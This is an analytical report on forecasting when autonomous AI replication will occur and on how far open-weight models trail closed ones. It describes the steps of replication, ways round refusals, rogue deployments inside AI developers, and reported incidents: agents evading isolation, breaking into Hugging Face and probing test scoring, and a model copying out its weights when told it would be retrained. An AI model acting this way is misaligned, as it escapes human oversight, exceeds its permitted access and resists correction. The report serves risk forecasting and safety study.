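# How the lag of open-weight AI models affects forecasts of autonomous replication

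## What is being forecast, and what is the open-weight lag?

Autonomous replication means an AI agent obtaining computing power, running copies of itself on it and keeping them going, all without human help. Researchers have tested AI systems for the necessary skills since 2023, and forecasters have tried to predict when the first uncontrolled case will occur. Many of them watch open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, more closely than the stronger closed models that developers keep on their own servers. Open-weight models lag closed ones by some months. A forecaster who expects a closed model to become capable of replication on a certain date must therefore also estimate how much later a downloadable model will match it, and how long after that an uncontrolled copy will be running.

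### What it takes to run a model

The language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude consist mainly of weights, which are numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A model often has hundreds of billions of them. Training sets these numbers, which capture what the model has learned, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on release policy. Anyone with a copy of the weights can therefore run the model without paying to train it again. They can also change its behaviour by training it a little further on data they choose, which is called fine-tuning.

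To run a model, an operator loads its weights into the memory of specialised chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), which do the arithmetic needed to produce each piece of text. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model Alibaba released in July 2025, has 235 billion parameters, which take up 235 gigabytes at one byte each. Smaller models need less memory but are less capable. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite test score, the strongest closed model scored 60 in June 2026. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best model that fits on one server scores ten points below the top of that index, and the best that fits on one GPU scores 23 points below. People who lack the hardware rent it from cloud providers. A replicating agent would have to do the same or break into somebody else's machines.

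A model on its own only turns text into more text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "AI agent" for a system that can also use tools and act on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal, with little or no human oversight. A second piece of software, the agent harness, gives the model these abilities. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. The harness sends the model a goal and a list of possible actions. The model writes out some reasoning and names its next action. The harness carries out that action, such as running a command or opening a web page, and adds the result to the model's next input. The cycle then repeats. A complete copy of an agent therefore needs the weights, the harness and a machine with the right software to run both.

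### Open-weight, closed and open-source models

A closed model's weights stay with its developer. Customers use the model through an app, or connect their own software through an application programming interface (API), and the developer's servers send back the answers. The developer can therefore monitor the traffic, refuse a customer or withdraw the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters the public can download. The same company can release both kinds of model. OpenAI, for example, keeps GPT-5.5 closed but published the weights of a smaller model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025.

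A developer can open a closed model later, but cannot recall weights that others have already copied. Tse and colleagues add that the developer can no longer see how those copies are used or push a correction to all of them. They nonetheless leave loss of control off their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they see no substantial evidence that it belongs there, and they say they will add it if such evidence appears. Their framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, which has a stake in this judgement because it publishes open-weight models. Forecasters who follow open-weight models are assuming that open release does increase the risk of loss of control.

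People often call open-weight models "open source", but that term comes from software and requires more than published weights. Under the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, users must be free to use, study, share and modify a system. Source code is enough for that with ordinary software, but an AI system also consists of data, settings and weights. According to BigDATAwire (2024), the definition therefore requires developers to publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and a full description of how they processed and filtered the data, though not the training data itself. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included this description of the data.

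The distinction hardly matters for replication. An agent needs the weights and software that can run them, not the history of the training data, and a restrictive licence would not physically stop it.

### The parts of autonomous replication

Kinniment and colleagues, at the evaluation group now known as METR, wrote of "autonomous replication and adaptation". They counted a system as capable of it to the extent that it can, on its own, make money, use it to get more computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and notice when a strategy is failing and switch to another. *RepliBench*, a later set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, instead uses four categories: obtaining the model's weights, deploying them on new machines, obtaining money or computing power, and persistence, which means keeping access to those machines and staying out of human control for long periods.

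The two schemes differ most over theft. Some RepliBench tasks require the agent to smuggle weights out of a guarded environment. Kinniment and colleagues left that skill out on purpose, because they wanted a threshold that would still mean something after a leak. Open release has the same effect as a leak, in that the file is there for the taking. For an open-weight model, four parts remain:

- Obtaining computing power. In one RepliBench task the agent has to open an Amazon Web Services account, and must get through simulated email and text-message checks on the way.
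- Placing and starting a copy. Another task has the agent set up a working copy on a second machine, and then checks whether the copy can repeat the feat.
- Staying in operation. This can be as simple as a script that restarts the agent whenever its machine reboots, which Kinniment and colleagues set as a task, or as involved as a hidden command system across a network of machines.
- Covering costs. The agent has to earn, beg or steal enough to pay for its machines. RepliBench includes an identity check of the kind that banks use, which the agent must fool with an invented selfie and a matching identity card.

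Some researchers use "self-replication" for the copying step alone, though an agent that can copy itself but cannot pay its cloud bill will stop when the credit runs out. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses the word to mean that an agent reproduces its weights, application code and runtime environment on other machines without supervision. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) describes copying as one essential step within the wider METR scheme, although its title could suggest that the whole scheme has been completed.

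Tests of component tasks give better evidence that a model cannot replicate than that it can. The AI Security Institute argues that a model which cannot do all the component tasks probably cannot replicate, but it does not claim that a model which passes them all could combine them in the real world. Kinniment and colleagues point out that even a failed test is limited evidence, because it measures one particular agent, and somebody else may get more out of the same weights with fine-tuning or a better harness. Once the weights are public, anyone can keep trying such improvements indefinitely.

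### Three events with three dates

A prediction that "AI will be able to replicate by 2027" might refer to any of three events.

A forecast of autonomous replication might refer to when a capable model first exists. A class of models reaches its crossing date when one of them first becomes capable enough to replicate autonomously, and closed and open-weight models have separate crossing dates. The closed crossing date may pass without the public knowing, because leading developers do not always release their most capable models, as the research group Epoch AI noted in May 2026.

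The event being forecast might be that anyone can download a capable model. The release date is public, but people may find out whether the model is capable enough only after months of work with it.

Or it might mean that a replicating agent is running that no person or organisation directs or can reliably switch off. The release-to-event delay is the time between the release of capable weights and the start of such an agent. There is a delay because someone has to assemble the harness, find the first machine and launch the agent, and early attempts may fail.

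Ånestrand's *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a scenario that branches off from the better-known *AI 2027*, dates the events separately. In it, a developer builds the first model capable of replicating without human control in early 2026. The first wave of "rogue" systems comes about six months later, almost as soon as a developer openly releases a sufficiently capable model. A reader could accept Ånestrand's view of both models and still expect the wave much later, if they think people need longer to turn the weights into a system that supports itself.

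### Deliberate launches and unprompted copying

A person may start such a system on purpose, by giving an agent some cryptocurrency and telling it to earn more and spend it on copies of itself. An agent given an ordinary job may also start copying itself unasked. One test for this, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, puts agents where an automated process keeps scaling down running services to reclaim resources, so that replication is one way to survive. Willingness to replicate varies separately from the skill to do it. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) reports that models with identical success rates at replication can present very different levels of risk.

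A model's unwillingness would not prevent a deliberate launch for long. Kinniment and colleagues wanted to measure ability alone, so whenever a model refused a step, a human overseer replaced the refusal with a statement that it would carry on. In one test, which asked the agent to obtain a student's password with a fraudulent email, the overseer did this ten times, or for about 6% of the agent's actions. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals more lastingly by fine-tuning the model. A deliberate launch therefore needs a capable model and one willing person, whereas replication that starts unprompted needs a capable model that is inclined to copy itself. Because many people can download the weights, willingness looks like the smaller obstacle to a deliberate launch, and the date depends mostly on ability.

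Either kind counts if nobody can stop it. Ånestrand uses much the same rule. In the scenario, 70% of rogue systems exist to earn money, and most of those pay into accounts belonging to the people who launched them, but Ånestrand still classes them as rogue because they operate beyond anyone's control. An agent whose owner can shut down every copy by closing a cloud account would not qualify, however many copies it had made.

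### The lag and the score gap

The lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model reaching the same level. The score gap is the difference in score between the best closed and the best open-weight model on the same day.

Suppose a closed model first scores 150 on some test in January, and no open-weight model reaches 150 until June. The lag at that level is five months. If the best closed model scores 158 in June, the score gap that day is eight points. On a chart of score against date, the lag is the horizontal distance between the two curves and the score gap is the vertical distance. The same lag can occur with different score gaps. If the best closed score had stayed at 150 through June, the lag would still have been five months, but the score gap in June would have been zero. Forecasting a date requires the lag, because converting a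 score gap into months requires a further assumption about how fast open-weight scores are rising.

Analysts measure the lag in slightly different ways. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a post about the WeirdML benchmark, follows the definition directly by showing, for each accuracy threshold, the months between the first closed model to reach it and the first open-weight one. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, starts from an open-weight release and looks back for the earliest closed model with at least the same score. By that method, GLM-5.2, with 51 points on the Artificial Analysis index, matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months before. Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, so the 3.4-month lag applies only to a score of 51, and nobody could yet observe how long open-weight models would take to reach 60. Anyone who applies a past lag to a capability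 that open-weight models have not reached assumes that the lag will hold.

The measured lag also depends on when two scores count as equal. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and treats an open-weight model as having caught up once the closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open-weight model had to have the higher estimated score, Epoch's average lag for early 2026 would rise from four months to six. The lag also varies by skill, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

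A calculation has to use the same starting point throughout. Suppose a developer keeps a capable model in-house for six months before releasing it. A forecaster who counts from the day the model was ready gets a closed crossing date six months earlier, and a lag six months longer, than one who counts from its release. Either starting point works, but taking the crossing date from one and the lag from the other makes the forecast wrong by six months.

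The basic reasoning is that the first uncontrolled self-running system should appear on the date a closed model crosses the capability threshold, plus the open-weight lag, plus the delay between the open-weight model's release and the system's appearance.

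## Why would the first uncontrolled systems run on open-weight models?

That sum includes the open-weight lag on the assumption that the first uncontrolled system will run on an open-weight model, although a closed model will be capable enough sooner. Ånestrand's scenario is based on the same assumption. The reason is that a closed model's developer keeps some control over every running copy, while nobody has such control over a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

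### What open release changes

An agent that runs on open weights doesn't need to steal them, and it doesn't need to copy them from its current machine when it moves, because it can download them. Air, Volkov and colleagues found in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) that some agents in a laboratory test of replication downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had suggested this to them.

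The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that release is also permanent. No provider can cut the agent off from its model. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which could ban an agent, but other companies can host the same weights, so the agent can move to another host or to a machine its launcher owns. The agent still needs computers, an internet connection and usually money, and the companies that supply those can refuse it.

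According to AISI, anyone who holds the weights can also undo the safety training, often easily. AISI's testers did not need to do this with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. It occasionally refused their hacking tasks, but they got past the refusals by retrying a few times. In the tests by Air and colleagues, one of Alibaba's Qwen models refused 62% of the time in the first stage and never in the second.

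Closed models also sometimes fail to refuse, but their providers add other protections. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI reports that on one test, a model's tendency to attack the computer systems around it could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions. People who run open weights choose their own harness and instructions, so they can leave such protections out.

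Developers expect outsiders to remove safeguards, and some test how dangerous the resulting model could be. OpenAI did this by fine-tuning its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b for harmful purposes. According to METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025), these experiments covered biological and chemical risks and cybersecurity, but not autonomous replication. Air and colleagues note that OpenAI had moved it from the list of dangers that can delay a release to a list for research.

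### Why the most reckless person decides

A few companies decide what agents running on a closed model may do, while everyone who has an open-weight model and a suitable machine makes that decision separately, and it takes only one of them to launch a replicating agent.

Suppose 5,000 people are able to launch an uncontrolled system, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^5,000, or about 99%. A single company with the same one-in-a-thousand chance would almost certainly hold back. Now suppose a campaign persuades 90% of these people never to do it. There is still a 39% chance that at least one of the remaining 500 will. The typical person's caution therefore makes little difference, because the outcome depends on the few who are least cautious.

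Someone who releases a self-replicating agent may mean no harm. In a related problem that philosophers call the unilateralist's curse, each member of a group can act alone, so the one who most overestimates the benefits decides for everyone. *Personality Self-Replicators* (eggsyntax, 2026) gives an example from early 2026. The creator of a project called Automaton was eager to make and release self-replicating agents, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, tried unsuccessfully to explain why this was a bad idea.

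Air and colleagues expect both criminals and state-backed hackers to want malware that can find new weaknesses and adapt as it spreads. But such groups usually want to keep control of their tools, so their agents would count as uncontrolled only if the groups lost that control or gave it up.

The size of the group is easier to estimate than how likely its members are to launch such an agent. By March 2026, users of the code-sharing site GitHub had made about 51,000 copies of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent harness. Most of them presumably had no interest in replication, and nobody has measured how many people would launch such an agent. If the chance per person were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the probability of at least one launch among 5,000 people would be only 0.5%. Their decisions are also not fully independent, since a new law or a widely reported disaster could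 deter many of them at once. A launch can also fail, and the most reckless people may not be the most skilled.

### The alternatives to open weights

An uncontrolled system could also run on a closed model in three ways, which differ in what the agent or its launcher must obtain and in who could stop the system.

| Route | What it requires | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | A public download, a harness and machines that can run the model | Suppliers of machines and money, copy by copy |
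| Stolen or self-copied closed weights | The developer's guarded weights and machines that can run them | The developer before the weights leave; afterwards only suppliers of machines and money |
| Rented closed model | A few text files, a small server and paid access to the model | The model's provider, as well as suppliers of machines and money |
| Closed agents inside the developer | Use of the developer's computers without its staff noticing | The developer |

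### Stolen or self-copied closed weights

Customers never receive a closed model's weights, so the model can run outside the company only if a hacker, an employee or an agent working inside the company steals them. The weights are also large, and eggsyntax estimates that a model with 500 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte. Some developers, eggsyntax adds, have begun to guard against models copying themselves to outside machines. The thief may also need specialised hardware to run the most capable models.

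Some models have tried to copy out their own weights in staged tests. Air and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy out its weights in 35–80% of trials, depending on the setting, compared with 0.5% in a control group. They also cite AISI's December 2025 report, which recorded no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in the institute's own tests. Escape attempts therefore seem possible but uncommon, and a model that made one would still have to get past the developer's security.

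Weight security matters most during the lag, when the only models capable of replication are closed. Securing their weights keeps these models off machines that their developers do not control. Once an equally capable open-weight model is out, stealing closed weights matters much less. *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* similarly argues that stolen weights are not worth much more than free ones if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. A longer lag would make theft more tempting.

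A theft would also let fewer people launch an uncontrolled system than an open release would. The thieves could remove the safety training, as Banerjee notes, but a government that stole a leading model would have good reason not to share it. If the thieves published the weights, the effect would be the same as an open release, and the lag would disappear for that model.

### Agents that rent a closed model

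An agent can also copy itself without copying its model. An OpenClaw agent gets its identity from a few text files, totaling about 50 kilobytes, which hold its instructions, character and some notes. The harness is free to download. A company such as Anthropic or OpenAI runs the model, and the agent pays to send it requests. To make a second agent, the first copies its text files to another server and starts the harness there. eggsyntax calls such agents personality self-replicators.

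eggsyntax expects them to appear before agents that carry their own weights, because copying a few small files takes far less skill than moving and running a large model. They are also easier to stop. The model's provider can refuse their requests, and every copy that depends on that provider then stops working. In March 2026 eggsyntax considered this a powerful check, because open-weight models were still poor at long tasks and only a few companies offered models that were good enough. Partly for that reason, eggsyntax put the chance of serious harm from these agents in 2026 below 20%, leaving out scams that people start themselves.

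Readers of the post disagreed about how soon the danger would come. One gave a 50% chance that such agents would appear by the end of 2026. Another thought that the closed models of the time were intelligent enough but would not go along with a harmful scheme. This reader expected the danger to become serious in six to nine months, when open-weight models would match the best closed models of March and anyone could remove their safeguards. A third warned that an agent might rent a closed model until the provider blocked it and then switch to an open-weight one, after which no provider could shut the agent down.

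Eggsyntax largely agreed on that last point. Agents that can run on open weights would be much harder to shut down, and eggsyntax expects the two kinds of replicator to merge into one threat as models improve. The disagreement is about what happens before then, particularly whether closed models' refusals and their providers' vigilance will hold.

Providers may struggle to notice these agents. In the same discussion, eggsyntax pointed out that providers already process tens of trillions of tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and that a successful agent would try to look like ordinary traffic. A provider can block an agent running on a rented model once it has identified the agent, but identifying it may take a long time, and the blocked agent could then move to a competitor.

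This makes it uncertain whether such an agent would count as an uncontrolled self-running system. It does not count if its provider can reliably block it. An agent that runs unnoticed for months might count, because nobody directs it and nobody has stopped it, although a company could. A forecaster who counts such an agent should not add the open-weight lag, because it uses a closed model from the start.

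### The case for watching closed models

The lag would also be irrelevant if closed agents got out of control inside the companies that build them. Closed models are the most capable, so they reach any given level of ability first. The best model in AISI's tests of hacking skills, which began in 2023, has consistently been a closed one. Agents inside a developer also have the weights and chips close at hand, and the developer pays the bills.

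METR calls a group of agents that run without human knowledge or permission a "rogue deployment". For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR staff access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not make it very hard to remove. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to remove within months.

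In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to keep them offline, then broke into parts of Hugging Face and OpenAI's research systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated were communicating with one another, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

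The incident shows that closed agents can work together for days against their developer's intentions and gain unauthorized access to computers. It does not show that they can support themselves, because they ran on OpenAI's machines at OpenAI's expense. Their actions were aimed mainly at learning how the test's scoring worked, not at surviving. Their attack on Hugging Face faded after many of the runs ended on July 12, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off their access the next day. OpenAI began stopping the remaining test runs on July 19 and later quarantined the weights of the main model involved. OpenAI did not mention any copying of weights to outside machines in its account.

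The last week is less clear. The agents gained further control of OpenAI's systems after July 13, but the investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover that period. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in The Peak's *The tech world is getting nervous about AI safety*, argues that the public evidence is consistent with agents having set up lasting rogue deployments inside OpenAI after July 12. The evidence does not establish that they did so.

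Anthropic found that its models had also escaped, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. An open-weight model, Kimi K3, reached the internet during a security firm's test, though the firm had not meant to give it access. It searched GitHub for answers and attacked nobody, eSecurity Planet reports in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*. The most serious known case involved closed models.

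In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the July investigators, estimates that within six months, by about February 2027, the best agents will probably be able to keep a hidden, lasting deployment running inside an AI company. These agents could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them. If Cotra is right, the first uncontrolled system could be a closed model running on its developer's own computers.

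The route with the more capable models will not necessarily come first, because the two routes require different abilities and a model could have one set without the other. An agent running inside a developer does not have to earn money, but it must stay hidden from the people who own its machines and have strong reason to stop it. If someone deliberately launches an agent on open weights, it has no such owner to hide from but must keep itself supplied with computing power.

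A longer lag delays the first uncontrolled open-weight system, but it also makes that system less likely to be the first overall, because closed agents have more time to escape before it appears. Suppose the lag is five months and an uncontrolled system appears three months after a capable open-weight model is released. Closed agents then have eight months to escape first, counted from the day a closed model becomes capable of replication.

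### Which premises are firm

The premises about the weights are firm because nobody can recall published copies and no model provider can switch them all off. The premise that people can undo safety training is nearly as firm. AISI says that no current approach guarantees safety, though researchers may find safeguards that are harder to remove.

The premise about reckless deployers is weaker. Somebody will probably try, given how many people have access and the example of Automaton. It is much less certain that someone willing will also have the skill and means soon after a capable release.

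The claim that open-weight systems will come first depends most on whether the companies behind closed models can secure their weights, find and block agents that rent their models, and contain the agents they run themselves. OpenAI had not applied its usual monitoring to the tests involved in the July incident, and it believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Forecasters who add the open-weight lag to their date are therefore also assuming that these companies will keep control of their models for at least that long.

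## How far behind are open-weight models in general?

Estimates made in 2026 put the lag at about two to ten months. The analysts mostly look at the same few models, but they use different tests, different rules for when one model has caught up with another, and different start and end dates for measuring the lag. A forecaster who picks a figure without checking these choices can easily be wrong by several months.

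### How Epoch AI arrives at four months

The best-documented estimate is the one Epoch AI published in May 2026, which uses the Epoch Capabilities Index. No single benchmark covers several years of progress, because a benchmark can't separate the leading models once they answer nearly everything on it correctly. The index avoids this problem by putting the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on one scale, so analysts can compare two models that never took the same test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method.

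For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that links a model's capability to its expected score. In simplified form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores rise as capability grows. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all these values together from every benchmark result it has, and it scores only models with at least four results. The units are arbitrary. Epoch set them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

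To get the lag, Epoch AI's analysts worked through every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day they:

1. took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score among those already out;
2. looked back through the models that had held the overall lead, for the latest date on which the leader was not significantly better than this one;
3. counted the days since that date.

The daily counts average four months.

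They used the bootstrap to decide whether a leader was significantly better. They repeatedly drew at random from their benchmark scores, so that some scores appeared more than once and others not at all, and refitted the whole index each time. If the open-weight model came out ahead of the older leader in at least 5% of the repetitions, they counted it as having caught up. This rule is lenient, since an open-weight model can come out behind in 95% of the repetitions and still count as having caught up.

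The last day of the period illustrates how much this matters. The best open-weight model in Epoch's data was then Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with an ECI score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score on November 18, 2025, with 153.5. If Kimi K2.6 needs the higher estimated score to count as level, the latest date on which it would have matched the leader is November 17, and the lag is 192 days. If a statistical tie is enough, and the bootstrap cannot separate Kimi K2.6 from GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 2.6 points more, the date moves to February 4, 2026, the day before the stronger GPT-5.3 Codex came out, and the lag falls to 113 days. Over the whole period, requiring the higher score raises the average lag from four months to six.

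Six months seems the better estimate for forecasting replication, because four months is closer to the earliest catch-up that the data can't rule out. The lenient rule also produces shorter lags when scores are less certain, because uncertain scores are harder to tell apart. An open-weight model could therefore look closer to the frontier simply because it has few test results.

The score gap over the same months averaged 8 ECI points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived. At that rate, 8 points take 8/14 of a year, or 6.9 months. This is closer to the strict figure of six months than to four, as expected, because a score gap makes no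 allowance for ties.

### The estimates of 2024 and 2025

In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the lag at about three months. The calculated figure was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3, and the score gap was 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14. The analysts drew one line for the best score of any model and another for the best open-weight score, then averaged the horizontal distance between them over the range of scores where they could measure it, rather than going day by day. They also covered a much longer period, from January 2023 to October 2025. Given the wide intervals and the change of method, the increase from three months to four is poor evidence that open-weight models fell further behind.

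A 2024 study by Epoch AI, reported by TIME, gave a very different estimate, putting the best open models about one year behind. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. In the October 2025 analysis, however, the same Llama model matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model when Llama was released, so for a while there was no gap.

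Both descriptions of Llama 3.1 405B are right, because closed models had improved little between March 2023, when GPT-4 scored 126 on the ECI, and June 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130. Llama, which scored 129, was the first open-weight model to pass GPT-4's score, and it came out 16 months after GPT-4. But it came out only 33 days after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first closed model to reach Llama's score.

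### Why one release gives several lags

A strong new open-weight model usually passes several older closed models at once, and the lag is different for each. For example, in Epoch AI's September data, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3. The previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, had scored 152.0, so Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to reach any of the scores in between.

| ECI level | First closed model to reach it | Release date | Lag when Kimi K3 reached it |
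|---|---|---|---|
| 153 | Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | 240 days |
| 155 | GPT-5.2 Pro | December 11, 2025 | 217 days |
| 156 | GPT-5.3 Codex | February 5, 2026 | 161 days |
| 157 | GPT-5.4 Pro | March 5, 2026 | 133 days |

These lags use the estimated scores without allowing for ties, and they run to July 16, the release date in Epoch's data. If the weights became public after that date, each lag grows by the difference.

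The lag is 4.4 months at Kimi K3's own score, but it averages 6.3 months over all the levels that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to reach. The average is the better guide for forecasters, because they don't know where on the scale the ability to replicate lies, and it is unlikely to be exactly at a new open-weight model's score. Analysts who measure the lag only at each new model's own score will tend to report lags that are too short for forecasting replication.

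### Lag at release and lag today

Raschka looked back in this way on December 3, 2026, so the figures in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) are the most recent. Raschka used the Progress Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which, like the ECI, puts models from different years on one scale. Artificial Analysis estimates the index with item response theory, the family of statistical methods that includes the formula above. Raschka counted from the day the weights became public and considered only publicly available closed models.

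Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3. The lag grew only because time had passed, as neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor the closed model it matched, Claude Fable 5.1, had changed. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind on its release on December 1 and 177 days behind two days later.

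The lag at release measures how long a catch-up took. The lag today is the age of the best capability that anyone can download. It grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, and then it drops. Epoch's daily average includes this waiting time, which is one reason it is longer than Raschka's figures for the best releases. The forecasting calculation uses the time between two release dates, so the lag at release is the right measure.

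The lag at release varies widely in Raschka's earlier examples, from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 95 for Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1. The lag behind the current frontier can't be measured yet, because no open-weight model has matched Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368 on December 3, against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

"Open-weight" and "Chinese" are separate categories, as the difference between Kimi and Ergo shows, although Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models. Epoch AI has also estimated that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. That figure is not an estimate of the open-weight lag, because it includes closed Chinese models and doesn't measure how far American open-weight models lag.

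### Different tests, different lags

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on April 24, 2026, is an extreme case. yaroslavvb found it only 2.2 months behind a closed model with the same score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the smallest lag in that record. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used its own set of benchmarks and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). Epoch AI's September data support the longer lag. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 149.2 there, and GPT-5 had passed that score eight and a half months before the model's release.

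CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind, but an evaluation of one model gives the lag of open-weight models in general only if that model is the best open-weight model available. Kimi K2.6, released four days before DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored higher on the ECI. By the same calculation, it was five months behind.

Estimates of Kimi K3's lag also vary by measure. It was 133 days behind on the ECI, measured at its own score, and 95 days behind on the Progress Index. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) combined four tests of agents into a composite on which Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5, a closed model that was then only about five weeks old. They add that their research firm, SemiAnalysis, still prefers Fable for its daily work, which they attribute partly to Anthropic's better products and partly to the limits of benchmarks. Developers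 can raise their scores on public tests by training models in practice environments that closely resemble the test tasks.

The gap also varies by kind of work. In Mozilla's September 2026 edition, Kimi K3 is ahead of closed models at building websites and almost level with the best of them at working in a command-line terminal. On a test of professional knowledge work, Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 63% of direct comparisons. On a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41%. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. A composite index averages over these differences, so the average gap may not apply to replication.

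Composites can also be misleading about the trend in the lag. In June 2026 Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) fitted a straight line to the lag on one composite index and extended it until the lag reached zero. The title is a joke about the result, and the post warns that a single index doesn't give a complete picture. On 3 December 2026, Raschka found a lag of 93 days.

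### Catching up with a new kind of ability

Cloutier and colleagues divided the history of language models into three eras and chose different tests for each, because each test suits the models of its time. Within an era, they set the best result on each test to 100, expressed the other results relative to it, and averaged them. They then measured how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began the era.

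In the first era, the tests covered school mathematics, short programs and general knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 70B, the first open-weight model to come near the frontier, scored 39.9 points against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and open-weight models did not close that gap until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. The second era began in September 2024 with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1 started 12.1 points behind, and an updated version closed the gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview. In the third era, that of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six.

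Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time has halved with each era. Three eras are very few for a trend, especially since the tests changed each time and the last value could be either 4.8 or 6 months, depending on which closed model started the agentic era. The individual catch-up times are more useful than the trend for forecasting replication, which may well depend on a new kind of ability that one closed model shows first. In that case, the time open-weight models took to match o1-preview or Opus 4.5 is close to what a forecaster wants to know.

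### Public and private tests

Epoch AI warns that its figure is probably too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are not published. A likely reason is that their developers tune them harder for public benchmarks.

In spring 2026, researchers estimated the size of this effect on 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public. They measured the lag separately at many score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and collected about 110 lags in total. For example, o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 crossed in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months for each. The recent lag was roughly 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

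This method suits forecasting because it measures the lag at many levels, not only at the score of the newest model. It also makes some results look odd. Kimi K2.5 was the first open-weight model to cross one threshold, about ten months after the first closed model did, but it was not ten months behind overall.

The private figure also has problems, several of which would make it too high. Researchers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese open-weight models on other companies' servers, where faulty set-ups can lower the scores. Some of the private benchmarks are not completely private. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, and closed models have answered ARC-AGI's semi-private questions through their developers' own APIs. Both kinds of access would help closed models cross thresholds sooner. Testing more closed models also makes it more likely that one crosses a threshold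 early by luck.

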